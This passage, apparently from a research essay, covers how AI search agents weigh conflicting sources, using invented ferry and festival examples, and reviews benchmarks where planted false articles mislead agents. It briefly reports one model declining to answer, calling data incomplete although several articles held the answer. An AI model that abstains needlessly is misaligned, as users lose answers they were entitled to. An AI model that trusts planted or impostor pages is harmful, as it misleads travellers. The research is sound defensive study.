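| Town hall scored 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.22 | 73% |
| Town hall scored 0.9, aggregators copied one calendar | 2.20 | 0.41 | 86% |

All the reliability figures are invented. In the first row, a source of unknown reliability is wrongly treated as one known to be right half the time. An organiser's notice about a festival is obviously more reliable than a coin toss, even if the agent has never seen that organiser's website before.

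The result does not depend much on the exact prior. The town hall prevails with any prior above about 0.77, and with a prior of 0.9 it would outweigh five independent aggregators, but not six.

It is more sensitive to the number of possible wrong answers. Suppose the sources disagree about the date instead, and there are ten equally likely wrong dates. The aggregators then win, with a total of 8.12 to the town hall's 4.50, because three independent sites would hardly ever give the same wrong date out of ten. But if the only plausible mistake is last year's date, the weights return to those in the table and the town hall wins.

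RA-RAG's rule would also give a different answer. With four sources, *v* is 1.4 for each aggregator and 2.6 for the town hall, so the aggregators win by 4.2 to 2.6. The rule gives a source with a reliability of 0.9 less than twice the weight of one at 0.6, while the logarithm gives it more than five times as much. In the paper, *N* is the largest possible number of different answers. If *N* were 2, as suits a yes-or-no question, the town hall would win by 0.8 to 0.6.

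### Thin records

When a source has too little data to score, the usual remedy is to add data from a larger group. If a page has too few facts, Knowledge-Based Trust combines it with other pages on the same site that cover the same kind of fact, and then with the whole site if necessary. An agent could go further and use data from similar sites, for example by taking the typical reliability of town hall websites as a prior for each one.

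An agent can also update the prior as evidence arrives. One method is to treat the prior as an imaginary record, such as ten past notices, nine of them right. If the agent then checks two real notices and both are right, the estimate rises to 11 out of 12, or 92%. If both are wrong, it falls to 9 out of 12, or 75%, and the three aggregators narrowly outweigh the town hall. The agent might check notices by comparing a council's old announcements with local newspaper reports published after the events.

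*Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) rated new sites from their articles without using the sites' names. A language model checked each article for false claims, bias, propaganda and misleading headlines, and a simple classifier combined the results into a rating of low, medium or high. On 60 sites whose articles were newer than the model, the ratings matched those of Media Bias/Fact Check 92% of the time. GPT-5.5's ratings, based on what it had learned about the sites in training, matched 56% of the time. The classifier was also given a score for page design but did not use it.

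The method made no mistakes on sites with at least eight articles, so it doesn't need a long record. But its reference ratings describe the general credibility of news sites, not their accuracy on a particular local subject, such as a ferry. It also checks facts through Google searches and may rate an article as only partly accurate if it can't verify some details, as would be the case for much of a good parish newsletter.

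User feedback could also provide evidence of reliability. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes a system that raises a source's score when it contributes to a correct answer and lowers it when it contributes to an error. This could work well for sites that answer questions every day. But a village website might be used for one question a year, and the feedback would come only after someone had made a trip based on the answer.

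Ba, Berti-Equille and colleagues concluded that no single truth-discovery method suits every case. They considered the problem especially hard when nothing is known about the sources and few people have reported yet. Both are often true of local questions.

### One site, several subjects

Knowledge-Based Trust can allow for differences between subjects by keeping a separate score for each kind of fact on a site, such as dates of birth, and using the site's overall score when there are too few examples. The separate scores are more relevant but rest on less evidence, so no level of detail is ideal.

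Trivial facts can inflate a site's overall score. Of the 100 highly rated sites that Google's researchers checked, 12 had too few facts worth knowing. On a site about Hindi films, for example, most of the extracted facts might be that a film is in Hindi. The researchers suggested giving less weight to facts that hardly vary from one item to the next.

To estimate how reliable a source is, software needs reliability data for each combination of source and subject, which *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* notes "is not available at scale". Until somebody collects it, a rough prior for a narrow category, such as town halls on their own events, is probably more useful than a precise score for a whole website.

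A language model can also rate each claim directly, though this has worked less well so far. In *ReliableRAG* (2026), a small model called GLM-4-Flash rated the credibility of whole documents and single facts. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it reached 0.86 for documents but only 0.67 for single facts, and a traveller's question usually depends on a single fact.

### Agreement without accuracy

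All these methods learn partly from agreement, so they can treat a common error as true. One remedy is to start with some known answers. When the Google team used Freebase, a large public database, to set its starting scores instead of giving every source the same score, the model's average squared error fell from 0.105 to 0.054. Some of that improvement may be circular, because Freebase also supplied most of the answers used to grade the results. An agent asking about a village festival would need a different set of known answers, because such databases rarely cover such events.

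Copy detection removes some of the false agreement, but it can't detect sources that coordinate a lie without copying each other's text, which Metales and colleagues describe as an open problem. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava had measured a related weakness in a simulation with 25 ordinary sources. Adding 1,000 fake sources that copied everything from one another could not overturn a single fact. But four fakes could overturn one when their leader was right about everything else and the others copied only 80% of their values. Overturning five facts this way took more than 700 fakes.

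Software that records where each claim came from can avoid counting the same source twice. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) borrows this idea from the study of hadith, reports about the Prophet Muhammad that scholars judge by grading each person in the chain that passed them on. In its system, a second chain strengthens a claim only if the two chains have different original sources and did not pass through the same family of language models. The system correctly gave no extra credit in eight test cases designed to catch double counting. However, it only works when the chain is known, and listings sites seldom publish where they got a date.

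### Borrowed trust

Assigning a high reliability prior to a category of sources gives impostors a reason to imitate it. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon acknowledge that an attacker who labelled a misleading page as government material would escape the penalty completely. The agent should therefore give the town hall's site a prior of 0.9 only after checking who runs it, using signs that are hard to fake.

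If the agent still doubts that the page is genuine, it can include that doubt in the score. Suppose a page is 90% likely to belong to the town hall, and a fake would be right half the time. The page's reliability is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86. Its weight falls from 2.20 to 1.82, which still outweighs the three aggregators. The aggregators would outweigh the page if the chance that it was genuine fell below about 68%, or below 86% if fakes were always wrong. The 90% should already allow for how rarely town halls publish genuine cancellation notices.

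Someone else can also take control of a genuine site. Hwang and colleagues warn that a reliable account may start to spread false information after being hacked, and RA-RAG would keep trusting the account until the system's next update. Eldifrawi and colleagues give this year's articles twice the weight of last year's, which lets a rating follow a gradual decline. This weighting wouldn't protect the first people to read a false notice on a hacked council website whose earlier notices were all correct.

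## What should an agent do when a local page contradicts an aggregator?

Reliability scores give an agent a starting point, but when two pages disagree, it can often find the reason by examining the pages themselves. One may be two years old, or about a different harbour. The procedure below looks for such reasons before it weighs one source against another:

1. Restate the exact claim.
2. Check that both pages concern the same place and date.
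3. Trace each page's claim to its origin.
4. Merge copies, so that they count as one report.
5. Verify who runs the local page.
6. Ask who could observe the fact.
7. Seek one independent check.

The agent then answers, or reports the disagreement if it can't resolve it.

### A Sunday boat in November

In an invented example, a traveller asks whether the ferry to a small island runs on Sunday 15 November 2026. The operator has one boat and a plain web page with a notice that reads "No Sunday boats from Sunday 1 November until Easter". Four travel sites, all much better designed, list a Sunday sailing at 10:30.

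The agent should restate "Does the ferry run on Sundays?" as the exact claim it needs to check, which is that the boat will take foot passengers to the island on 15 November. The answer may differ between July and November, so the exact claim keeps the agent from accepting a page that is right about summer Sundays. It also keeps the agent from assuming that there is a boat at all, as it would by searching for "Sunday ferry times".

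One of the four travel sites describes a car ferry to another island with a similar name, so it doesn't contradict the operator. Under the test in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026), sources are in substantive conflict if they contradict each other on a core fact or give significantly different dates or numbers, but not if one is merely more detailed. By that test, "daily sailings in season" would be compatible with the operator's notice, but the other three sites list "Sundays 10:30, all year", which conflicts with it.

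The operator's notice gives no year. But 1 November fell on a Sunday in 2026 and, before that, in 2020, so the notice is either current or six years old. An archived copy of the page from September 2026 shows only the summer timetable, so the operator must have posted the notice since then.

Next, the agent looks for the source of each claim. The notice's information comes from the operator, which sets the timetable. One travel site cites the regional tourist board's timetable for winter 2024–25. The other two name no source, but they misspell the pier's name the same way the first does.

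Research agents often skip this tracing. *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark of 100 research questions, tests how agents handle a false summary placed among accurate records. In one task, the agent has to find which supplier held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No single record gives the answer, so the agent has to combine certificate entries with delivery logs. *DRNOISE* then adds a short trade review that names the wrong supplier.

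Adding one such document per question cut accuracy by 66 to 88 percentage points for the four of five models that had done well without them. GPT-5.4 fell from 82% to 16%, although its searches had returned at least one accurate record for every question. It also stopped searching after an average of 4.5 searches instead of 7.1. When the researchers gave it all the records along with the false summary, it answered 91 of the 100 questions correctly, so it could usually reconcile the evidence when it had all of it.

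The wording of the instructions greatly affected accuracy. In the comparison run, GPT-5.4 got 12 questions right with the false summaries present. A general instruction to verify the answer raised that to 28, and an instruction to check any summary against the underlying records raised it to 67. This is good evidence for tracing claims, but with a large reservation, because the benchmark's records were always right and its summaries always wrong, so the second instruction came close to giving away the solution. A real ferry operator's page can be out of date, so the agent had to check the notice's date first.

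Once the agent has traced the three travel sites to the tourist board, it should count them as one report that is two winters old. Otherwise, further searching could make it more likely to accept a false claim. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) found this effect in experiments where Americans judged recent news articles. In the first experiment, encouraging people to search online raised the share who believed a false article by 5.7 percentage points, a relative increase of 19%. In the second, people judged an article before and after searching, and 17.6% of those who had correctly rejected a false one then rated it true.

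The harm fell mostly on people whose searches returned lower-quality results. The researchers note that low-quality outlets often reuse each other's stories, which then look like corroboration. An agent that searched for "Sunday ferry 10:30" would have the same problem, because it would mostly find more copies of the old timetable.

The agent still has to establish that the page belongs to the operator. Here the island council's website links to it, which is hard to fake. Often there will be no such link, and an agent should be careful about what it infers from the absence. When Eldifrawi and colleagues asked a Llama model to rate unfamiliar sites, it rated one low because it "couldn't find any information" about it. Media Bias/Fact Check also rated that site low, so the model was right, but the same reasoning would give a low rating to nearly every ferry company with one boat. The model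 rated the *Witney Gazette*'s site only medium, on the grounds that it appeared to be a local news website, while Media Bias/Fact Check rates it high.

The operator is best placed to know whether the boat sails, since it makes that decision. The tourist board presumably got its timetable from the operator, so the timetable is decent evidence that there was a Sunday boat two years ago. Both sources can be right if the operator has since dropped the sailing.

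Last, the agent looks for an independent check. It finds a post by the island's shop, dated Sunday 8 November, that says "No boat today, papers tomorrow." The shopkeeper had to meet the boat to get the papers, so an error in the operator's notice would not have caused an error in the post. Another travel site would be a poor choice for this check, as would the operator's Facebook page, where the same person could repeat the same mistake. The agent concludes that there is no boat on the 15th.

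The verdict would be reversed if the archive had held the same notice, word for word, in a copy from November 2020 and the shop had posted nothing. The operator's page would then be genuine but six years old, and the tourist board's timetable would be more recent. The agent should in that case favour the 10:30 sailing, but with much less confidence, and the travel sites would have been the better guide even though they copied.

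### Leaving the page

Checking who runs a page usually means looking elsewhere. Lateral reading means quickly leaving an unfamiliar page to see what others say about it, instead of judging it by its own features. For *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) studied how skilled people do this. They watched 10 historians, 10 professional fact checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates think aloud while using the live web, and scored their conclusions on three tasks.

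In the first task, participants had ten minutes to compare articles about bullying from two American medical organisations. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians has an estimated 200 to 500, and split from the Academy over adoption by same-sex couples. All ten fact checkers judged the Academy more reliable. Half of the historians equivocated, and 60% of the students chose the College.

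Many participants trusted the College's page because it had an abstract, a tidy layout and references to medical journals. The fact checkers left it after 32 seconds on average. One left after eight seconds, searched for the organisation's name, and learned about the split from Wikipedia. He then returned to the article and realised that its advice not to single out any group of children was probably aimed at programmes for gay pupils.

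The second task was to evaluate minimumwage.com, which describes itself as a project of a non-profit research institute. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels is behind both the site and the institute. All ten fact checkers discovered this, compared with six historians and 40% of the students, and the fact checkers took about half as long.

The fact checkers were slower than the students on the third task, which was to find out who had paid for a lawsuit over teachers' job security in California. They took 2 minutes 8 seconds on average, and the students took 1 minute 42 seconds. But the fact checkers chose their sources more carefully and confirmed the name more often. They scored 3.6 out of 4, compared with 2.4 for the historians and 2.3 for the students.

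One historian failed the third task by going straight to a primary source. He spent nearly three minutes reading the original court brief, which never mentions the funder. The brief is first-hand evidence of what the plaintiffs argued, but not of who paid their lawyers. An agent told only to "prefer primary sources" could easily make the same mistake.

The study shows convincingly that a page's appearance can mislead highly educated readers, but it is weaker evidence about obscure pages. It had only 45 participants, and in two of the tasks the site in question was less neutral than it looked, so suspicion helped. In the third, a correct answer from a single partisan site earned 1 point, while the same answer from an outlet such as the *Los Angeles Times* earned at least 3. No task tested whether lateral reading helps someone recognise that a little-known page is right. Lateral reading also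 works best when others have written about the source. The College has a Wikipedia entry, but a one-boat ferry service may have only a link from the council.

People can learn these habits, though the gains vary. *Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 controlled studies of teaching people to assess sources. The average gain was 0.42 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect, and courses in lateral reading produced the largest gains. But it estimated that the effect in a new study could be anywhere from −0.33 to 1.17. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions*, a randomised study of 2,666 German adults, found small improvements, and the groups no longer differed detectably after two weeks.

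Forgetting should be less of a problem for an agent, because its developers can put the instruction in every prompt. *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science* found lateral reading especially helpful when information about the source was scarce, which is more encouraging for obscure sources. However, its participants only saw a pop-up recommending the technique, which they could ignore.

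### What Anthropic's testers noticed

The best-known report of such instructions in a working AI product is Anthropic's June 2025 account of how it built its research agent, which Willison (2025) quotes in his blog post *Anthropic*. Human testers noticed that early agents kept choosing content farms over more authoritative pages that ranked lower in the search results, such as academic PDFs or personal blogs. Anthropic reported that adding rules of thumb about source quality to the prompts "helped resolve this issue".

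The passage gives no count of content-farm citations before and after the change, so "helped" could mean that they fell slightly or almost disappeared. The example of personal blogs suggests that the testers wanted the agent to use some obscure sources more, not just to use famous ones. *DRNOISE* offers firmer evidence that instructions can work, but in an artificial setting where the developers knew what kind of page would be wrong.

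### When to stop checking

Anthropic also reported that early agents were "scouring the web endlessly for nonexistent sources", so an agent needs a rule for when to stop. Suppose that before it finds the shopkeeper's post, the agent puts the chance that there is no Sunday boat at 70%. Let a wrong answer cost 10 and another check cost 2, counting both the traveller's wait and the computing. If the agent commits to the answer it favours:

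expected cost = chance of error × cost of error = 0.3 × 10 = 3

A check that would settle the matter carries a penalty of 2, which is less than the expected penalty for committing now, so the agent should check. The two penalties are equal at 80% confidence. If the shopkeeper's post raises the agent's confidence to 95%, the expected penalty for committing falls to 0.5, and the agent should stop checking.

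Few checks are conclusive. If a check is right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of the evidence so far, the agent should follow it whenever it contradicts the favoured answer. The remaining 10% chance of error adds 1 to the expected loss, and the check itself adds 2.

| Next step | Chance of error afterwards | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Answer now | 30% | 3 |
| A check that settles the matter | 0% | 2 |
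| An independent check that is right 90% of the time | 10% | 3 |
| Another copy of the old timetable | 30% | 5 |

With these numbers, a check that is right 90% of the time only breaks even. One that is right 70% of the time or less isn't worth doing, because it could never change the answer.

How sure the agent should be depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. If missing the boat would make the traveller miss a flight, a wrong answer might carry a penalty of 100, and the agent should keep looking for a decisive check until it is 98% sure. One mistake may also be worse than the other. If the penalty is 10 for wrongly promising a boat and 4 for wrongly ruling one out, an agent that has finished checking should promise a boat only if it is more than 71% sure there is one.

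### Wording the answer

*Attacks by Content* (2025), a paper on agents that encounter false information, describes best practice for human experts as presenting evidence that a source is reliable and explaining disagreements to readers. For the ferry, that could look like this:

> There is no ferry on Sunday 15 November. The operator's current winter notice, which has been up since September 2026, rules out Sunday boats from 1 November. Some travel sites list a 10:30 sailing, but that time comes from the tourist board's timetable for winter 2024–25. The operator's notice is newer, and the operator decides when the boat sails.

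The reply gives the answer first, for a reader who wants nothing else. It also mentions the 10:30 sailing, because the traveller may well have seen it and would otherwise wonder whether the agent had missed it. The agent should cite the operator's notice and the tourist board's timetable, since linking to all three travel sites would make one old report look like three separate ones.

A much worse answer would be "The ferry usually runs on Sundays at 10:30, but winter services may be reduced." It draws on both sources but doesn't tell the traveller whether the ferry will run on Sunday. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* classifies this kind of blending as a missed conflict.

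If the agent can't date the operator's notice, it should explain the problem:

> It is unclear whether a ferry runs on Sunday 15 November. A notice on the operator's page rules out Sunday boats from 1 November, but it has no year and may date from 2020. The tourist board's timetable for winter 2024–25 lists a boat at 10:30. I suggest phoning the operator before you travel.

This gives the traveller something to act on. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) describes a shared task that is similar in spirit. AI systems write questions that a careful reader should ask about a news article, along with a short report with citations, rather than labelling the article true or false.

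Not every disagreement deserves this treatment. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, matched the style of answer to the reason for the conflict:

| Why the sources differ | What the answer should do |
|---|---|
| They describe different, compatible things | Combine them without presenting a debate |
| Opinions or research findings conflict | Set out the views neutrally |
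| Some sources are out of date | Give the current answer, perhaps mentioning the older one |
| A source is wrong or misleading | Leave it out and answer from reliable sources |

The disagreement about the ferry comes from outdated information, so the answer should not present the operator and the travel sites as two sides of a debate. The rule to leave out a wrong source seems too strict when the user has probably already seen that source. For example, a traveller who has read about the Weldborough hot springs needs to hear that they don't exist.

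### Is this too much for a ferry time?

An agent needs the seven-step procedure only when sources conflict, and the first four steps often need little more than the pages already open. The full procedure may still seem excessive for a traveller's yes-or-no question, since Anthropic reported that its agents typically use about four times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as a chat, and systems of several agents about 15 times as many. An agent can save time by running its remaining searches in parallel, which Anthropic found cut research time by up to 90% for complex questions.

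The objection is right for some questions. If a mistake about a café's opening time meant a loss of 1 instead of 10, answering at 70% confidence would have an expected loss of 0.3, which is less than the loss of 2 from checking.

The worry about needless doubt is better supported. Cattan and colleagues tested models on 458 questions with real search results. Even when the sources agreed, or differed only because some were out of date, a common fault was to hedge or mention several possible answers. For example, one model reported that 258 people had visited the International Space Station by May 2022, then added that other sources gave a number above 260. A better answer gave the latest figure, 279 by March 2024, and identified the others as older.

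With ordinary instructions, the models answered in the appropriate style 59% to 68% of the time. Telling them the correct type of conflict raised this by 24 percentage points on average. Having them identify the type themselves before answering raised it by only 9 points, partly because even the best model was right just 65% of the time. An agent should therefore work out why its sources differ before it writes, but a developer shouldn't expect this alone to eliminate hedging.

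The arithmetic of the stopping rule also helps an agent decide when to include a warning. If a phone call would settle the matter and a serious error would be ten times as much trouble for the traveller as the call, suggesting the call makes sense when the chance of that error is above 10%. At 95% confidence, the agent can leave the suggestion out.

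## How can source-weighting judgment be tested?

A developer who wants an agent to stop checking at 95% confidence needs to know how often the agent is right when it reports 95%, and whether it follows the right page when a local source and an aggregator disagree. Existing benchmarks cover parts of this, but most score something slightly different.

### What current benchmarks reward

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SourceBench*, rated the pages that AI tools cite, not the text of the answers. They took 100 questions from five existing datasets, 20 each on shopping, multi-step research, fact-checking, debates and topics people had asked about on Quora. They collected 3,996 sources from eight language models with search, three AI search tools and Google. A language model scored each page from 1 to 5 on three measures of content (relevance, factual accuracy and objectivity) and five other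 measures (freshness, author accountability, ownership transparency, domain authority and layout clarity).

The overall score is out of 100, and each content measure counts one and a half times as much as each of the others. GPT-5's sources scored highest with 89.1, ahead of Grok 4.1 Fast's with 83.4 and those of the search tool Gensee with 81.8. One of the researchers also works for Gensee. Google came seventh of the 12 systems with 79.9, and Tavily, another search tool, came last with 78.3. GPT-5 led on six of the eight measures but not on relevance, where even Google scored slightly higher.

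The measures suit the team's aim of identifying sources that readers would trust and could easily check, but they are less suitable for finding out whether a ferry runs. Under the scoring rules, a small business's website gets 3 for domain authority, a page that lacks an expected author gets 2 for accountability, and a site with no ownership details gets 2 for transparency. Even "factual accuracy" depends partly on citations. A plausible claim without links gets 3 and one that cites primary sources gets 5, but a ferry operator has no other source to cite for its own timetable.

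Plain pages do better on layout clarity. A page without intrusive adverts gets 5, while the technology site PCMag gets 2 in one of the rules' examples. A US town hall site with a .gov address would also automatically get 5 for authority.

To see the overall effect, take the ferry operator whose plain notice correctly rules out Sunday boats, and a polished travel site that wrongly lists one. Reasonable scores under the published rules might be:

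| Measure | Operator's page (right) | Travel site (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 5 | 5 |
| Factual accuracy | 3 | 4 |
| Objectivity | 5 | 4 |
| Freshness | 3 | 5 |
| Author accountability | 2 | 4 |
| Ownership transparency | 2 | 4 |
| Domain authority | 3 | 4 |
| Layout clarity | 5 | 4 |
| Overall, out of 100 | 73 | 85 |

The grading model is given only the page, so it would probably miss the travel site's mistake about the boat. Even if it caught the mistake and cut the site's factual accuracy score to 1, the travel site would still score higher, 76 to 73.

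The team checked the grading model against two graduate students on 45 pages, the same pages that supplied the examples in its instructions. The model's scores differed from the students' by an average of about half a point on most measures but by 0.91 on freshness, which is worrying for notices that give no year. Among nine of the systems, those that scored higher on author accountability tended to answer fewer research questions correctly. Nine systems are too few to conclude much, but a page with a named author can still be wrong.

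*AuthorityBench* (2026) tests whether models can perceive a site's authority, which it defines by PageRank, a link-based measure of popularity. A perfect score would therefore show only that a model is excellent at recognising popular sites. Showing the models a page's text made their judgments worse, which is unsurprising because the text gives little indication of how many other sites link to the page.

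*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts and checks citations instead of rating publishers. Experts in 22 fields wrote its 100 research tasks, half in Chinese and half in English. Software pairs each statement in an agent's report with the web address it cites, fetches the page and checks whether it supports the statement. Gemini's 2025 research agent averaged 111 supported ("effective") citations per task with 81% citation accuracy, while Perplexity's averaged 31 with 90%.

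This method treats a parish council's page the same as a national newspaper's, which is an improvement for plain local pages. But like the citation audits described earlier, it gives full credit for a wrong date if the cited page contains the same error, and citing several copies of one calendar can raise the count.

The benchmark in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* does test for copies. It checks in turn whether an answer cites a relevant page, whether it has at least two sources, whether those have independent origins, and whether it handles any conflict properly. The team applied these checks to 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant from the Chinese company Tencent, that had all passed a check of the final answer. Even so, 85 relied on pages that were not independent, and another 32 overlooked a conflict in the pages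 the assistant had retrieved.

An answer that cites only the town hall's notice fails this benchmark's second check, for independence, however good the notice is. Many village events have no second independent source, so the best possible answer about them would get one of the lowest grades. The researchers acknowledge that when all the evidence has one origin, no honest answer can pass this check.

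Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, come closer to testing judgment against a known truth. They used GPT-5 to generate four imaginary worlds, with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, and wrote questions about them. They discarded questions that GPT-5 could usually answer without searching, which left 587. When they put a single false article at the top of the first search results, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, although all the true articles were still available and it could search almost without limit. Its average number of tool calls barely changed, from 6.5 to 6.6. A small group of people using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it.

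The six models tested are now old, but the method remains useful. Its main limitation here is that an agent could score well by following the majority, because the false claim typically appeared on one page while several articles supported the truth. In Jurilovca, following the majority would have meant following the travel agencies. *DRNOISE* is one-sided in a different way, because its summaries are always wrong.

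### An invented cherry festival

A fairer test would include some cases where the local page is right and others where the aggregator is. Researchers have used several parts of the design proposed below, but none of the benchmarks above combines them.

Suppose an invented village holds a cherry festival. The town hall's page gives the date as 14 June, with no year, and a listings site gives 20 June. In one version, the town hall has moved the festival to 14 June 2026 and the listings site still shows the old date. In the other, the town hall's page is left over from 2025 and the 2026 festival is on 20 June. All the dates fall on weekends, so the day of the week doesn't show which date is right.

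The two versions must also differ in evidence the agent can find, or good judgment won't help. In the first, a bus company announces that the high street will be closed on Sunday 14 June. In the second, an archived copy shows that the town hall's page already gave the same date in May 2025. Before using a case, the designer should check that careful people can solve it from the same pages, as Shah and Ozgur did for a sample of their questions.

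The designer can then vary other features while leaving the rest of the case alone:

| Feature | Versions | Should the answer change? | Used or proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which source is right | Town hall or listings site | Yes | Proposed, with equal numbers of each |
| Visual polish | Same text in a plain or professional design | No | Proposed |
| Copies of the listing | 1, 3 or 6 | No | Used by Schuster and colleagues, who repeated a table |
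| Date on the local page | This year's, last year's or none | Often | Proposed |
| Local identity | Genuine or impostor | Often | Proposed |
| Source names | Swapped, with content fixed | Depends on the names | Used by Song and colleagues, among others |

An agent has to ignore some of these features, such as professional design, and react to others, such as a notice's date. If it ignored them all, it would follow an outdated notice as readily as a current one.

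Many agents receive only a page's text, so for them the polished version needs tidier headings and more fluent prose rather than better photographs. The test should also vary the order of the pages. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) notes that agents tested on another benchmark, DeepHalluBench, favoured evidence they met early or repeatedly. If the copies always came first, the test could not separate the effect of order from the effect of repetition.

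The first five rows give 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 versions of each case. All 72 versions of the cherry festival case are about the same festival, so an agent that misread the village's name might fail them all. It would be better to invent many villages and use a few versions of each.

Invented villages give the designer complete control, but their pages may resemble one another more than real ones do. The test therefore also needs real cases where a local page and an aggregator disagree, with the truth established independently of both. Phoning the town hall is not enough to check its page, because the clerk may be looking at the same page. Photographs of the event or an account by somebody who attended would be better. The simplest approach is to save the pages before an event and then record what happened, using events too recent to be in the models' training data.

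### Swapping the names

The designer can measure how a site's name affects the agent by swapping the names on each pair of pages and varying the order, as Song and colleagues did with web addresses. Suppose one page gives the date as 20 June, and the agent follows it in 70% of trials when it carries a famous site's name and in 45% when it carries an unknown site's name. The change under label swap is then 25 percentage points.

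Whether a change after swapping the names is a fault depends on whose names they are. If both sites copy their dates from the same calendar, the change should be close to zero. If one name is the town hall's and the agent can confirm that the page is genuine, the agent should move towards the town hall's date, and a change of zero would be a failure. The proposed test should also report the two kinds of swap separately.

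Schuster and colleagues distinguish presumed credibility, which comes from general assumptions about a source, from reputed credibility, which comes from third-party reports. A town hall may have both, but its main advantage as a source for the date of its own festival is that it sets the date. An agent could rate government sources as highly credible without recognising this advantage. A test designer could check by replacing the organising town hall with the next village's, which is equally official but has no special knowledge of the festival.

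### Finding the page

Supplied pages test how an agent weighs evidence, but they can't show whether it would have found the town hall's page. That requires live search. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent finds the local page in 40% of live cases. It answers correctly 85% of the time when it has the page and 30% of the time when it doesn't:

live accuracy = 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 52%

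The agent's accuracy would rise from 52% to only 58% if it judged perfectly whenever it had the page, but to 85% if it found the page every time and judged no better than before. A developer who knew only the 52% figure could not tell which problem to work on, so the test should record every page the agent's searches returned and every page it opened.

*LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) is a live test of 100 tasks, built with more than 1,500 hours of human work. When a task needs current information, the question includes the date of the test. The right answers change over time, so the benchmark has no fixed answer key. It checks coverage with lists of questions, such as whether a report gives the size of a market for both requested years. If a similar question checked only whether an answer gives a date for a festival, a wrong date would pass. Somebody has to establish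 the correct date for each live case, preferably in the same week as the test.

Test designers should keep impostor pages in the supplied set, because a convincing fake town hall notice on the live web could mislead real visitors.

### Eighty out of a hundred

An unbalanced test can reward an agent that exercises no judgment. Suppose a test has 100 conflicts, and the aggregator is right in 80 of them. An agent that always trusts the aggregator scores 80%. An agent that examines the evidence and is right 75% of the time, whether or not the aggregator is right, scores 75%.

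| | Always trusts the aggregator | Examines the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the aggregator is right (80 cases) | 80 | 60 |
| Correct when the local page is right (20 cases) | 0 | 15 |
| Accuracy over all 100 cases | 80% | 75% |
| Average of the two accuracies | 50% | 75% |

The agent with no judgment wins on overall accuracy. The last row, which statisticians call balanced accuracy, gives both kinds of case equal weight:

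balanced accuracy = (accuracy when the aggregator is right + accuracy when the local page is right) ÷ 2

An agent that always trusted the local page would also get 50%, so an agent can't score well by always favoring the same kind of source. However, an agent that scores 100% on one type of case and 50% on the other has the same average as one that scores 75% on both, so the test should report the accuracy for each type alongside the average. With 50 cases of each type, an average of 75% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so a gap of a few points between two agents could easily be due to chance.

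Balance matters even more if developers use the cases for training. In Song and colleagues' experiment, models learned to favour a source that had the better product in 80% of their training examples.

Testers also need results at natural frequencies to estimate how many users will get a wrong answer. If aggregators were right in 80% of conflicts, the agent that always followed them would mislead fewer people than the one that examined the evidence. It would lose this advantage if aggregators were right in less than 75% of conflicts. A developer deciding which agent to release needs both sets of results, but calculating the natural-frequency results requires a random sample of conflicts from real searches. None of the benchmarks above has such a sample for local questions, so the true figure could be well above or below 80%.

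### Confidence and abstention

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of claims that prove correct. The Brier score measures it together with how well an agent separates its right answers from its wrong ones:

Brier score = average of (stated confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and lower scores are better. Suppose an agent gives ten festival dates with 90% confidence and six are right. Each right answer adds 0.1² = 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81:

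(6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) ÷ 10 = 0.33

If it had stated 60% each time, it would have scored 0.24. Stating 50% every time gives 0.25 however many answers are right, so the overconfident agent scored worse than it would have by marking the same answers as guesses. An agent that stated 90% for the six right answers and 30% for the four wrong ones would score 0.04, because it identified the doubtful dates.

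Shah and Ozgur used this measure, asking each model for its confidence from 0 to 100%. They found that calibration became much worse when the false article was present, because the models' accuracy collapsed while their confidence remained high.

A balanced test, in which the aggregator and the local source are each right half the time, can make a well-calibrated agent look overconfident. If aggregators are right in 80% of real conflicts, an agent with no other clue should put 80% on the aggregator's date. Its Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.16 at natural frequencies but 0.34 in the balanced test. Testers should therefore weight the Brier score by how often each type of case naturally occurs, once they have estimated those frequencies. They should also report accuracy with equal weights.

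When a conflict can't be settled from the web, an agent should explain the disagreement and suggest whom to ask. The designer can create such a case by taking a conflict that people can resolve and removing the decisive clue. Without the bus company's notice or the archived copy, an agent has no good way to choose between 14 and 20 June.

The test should report abstention rates separately for cases where the clue is missing and cases where it is present, because an agent that always told people to phone the town hall would be right whenever the clue was missing but fail to help when it was present. Shah and Ozgur describe an example of misplaced caution in which OpenAI's o1 made ten tool calls about computing prices and replied that the data was incomplete, although several articles contained the answer.

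A single score can combine accuracy and abstention by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −3 for a wrong answer. Answering then pays only if the agent is more than 75% likely to be right:

0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0

The agent has to know the penalty in advance because a different penalty would justify a different threshold. Some existing graders could not fairly score the proposed matched pairs with and without a clue. For example, the grader in *LongSearchEval* (2026) sensibly has no fixed preference for official or primary sources, but it has no category for unresolved conflicts.

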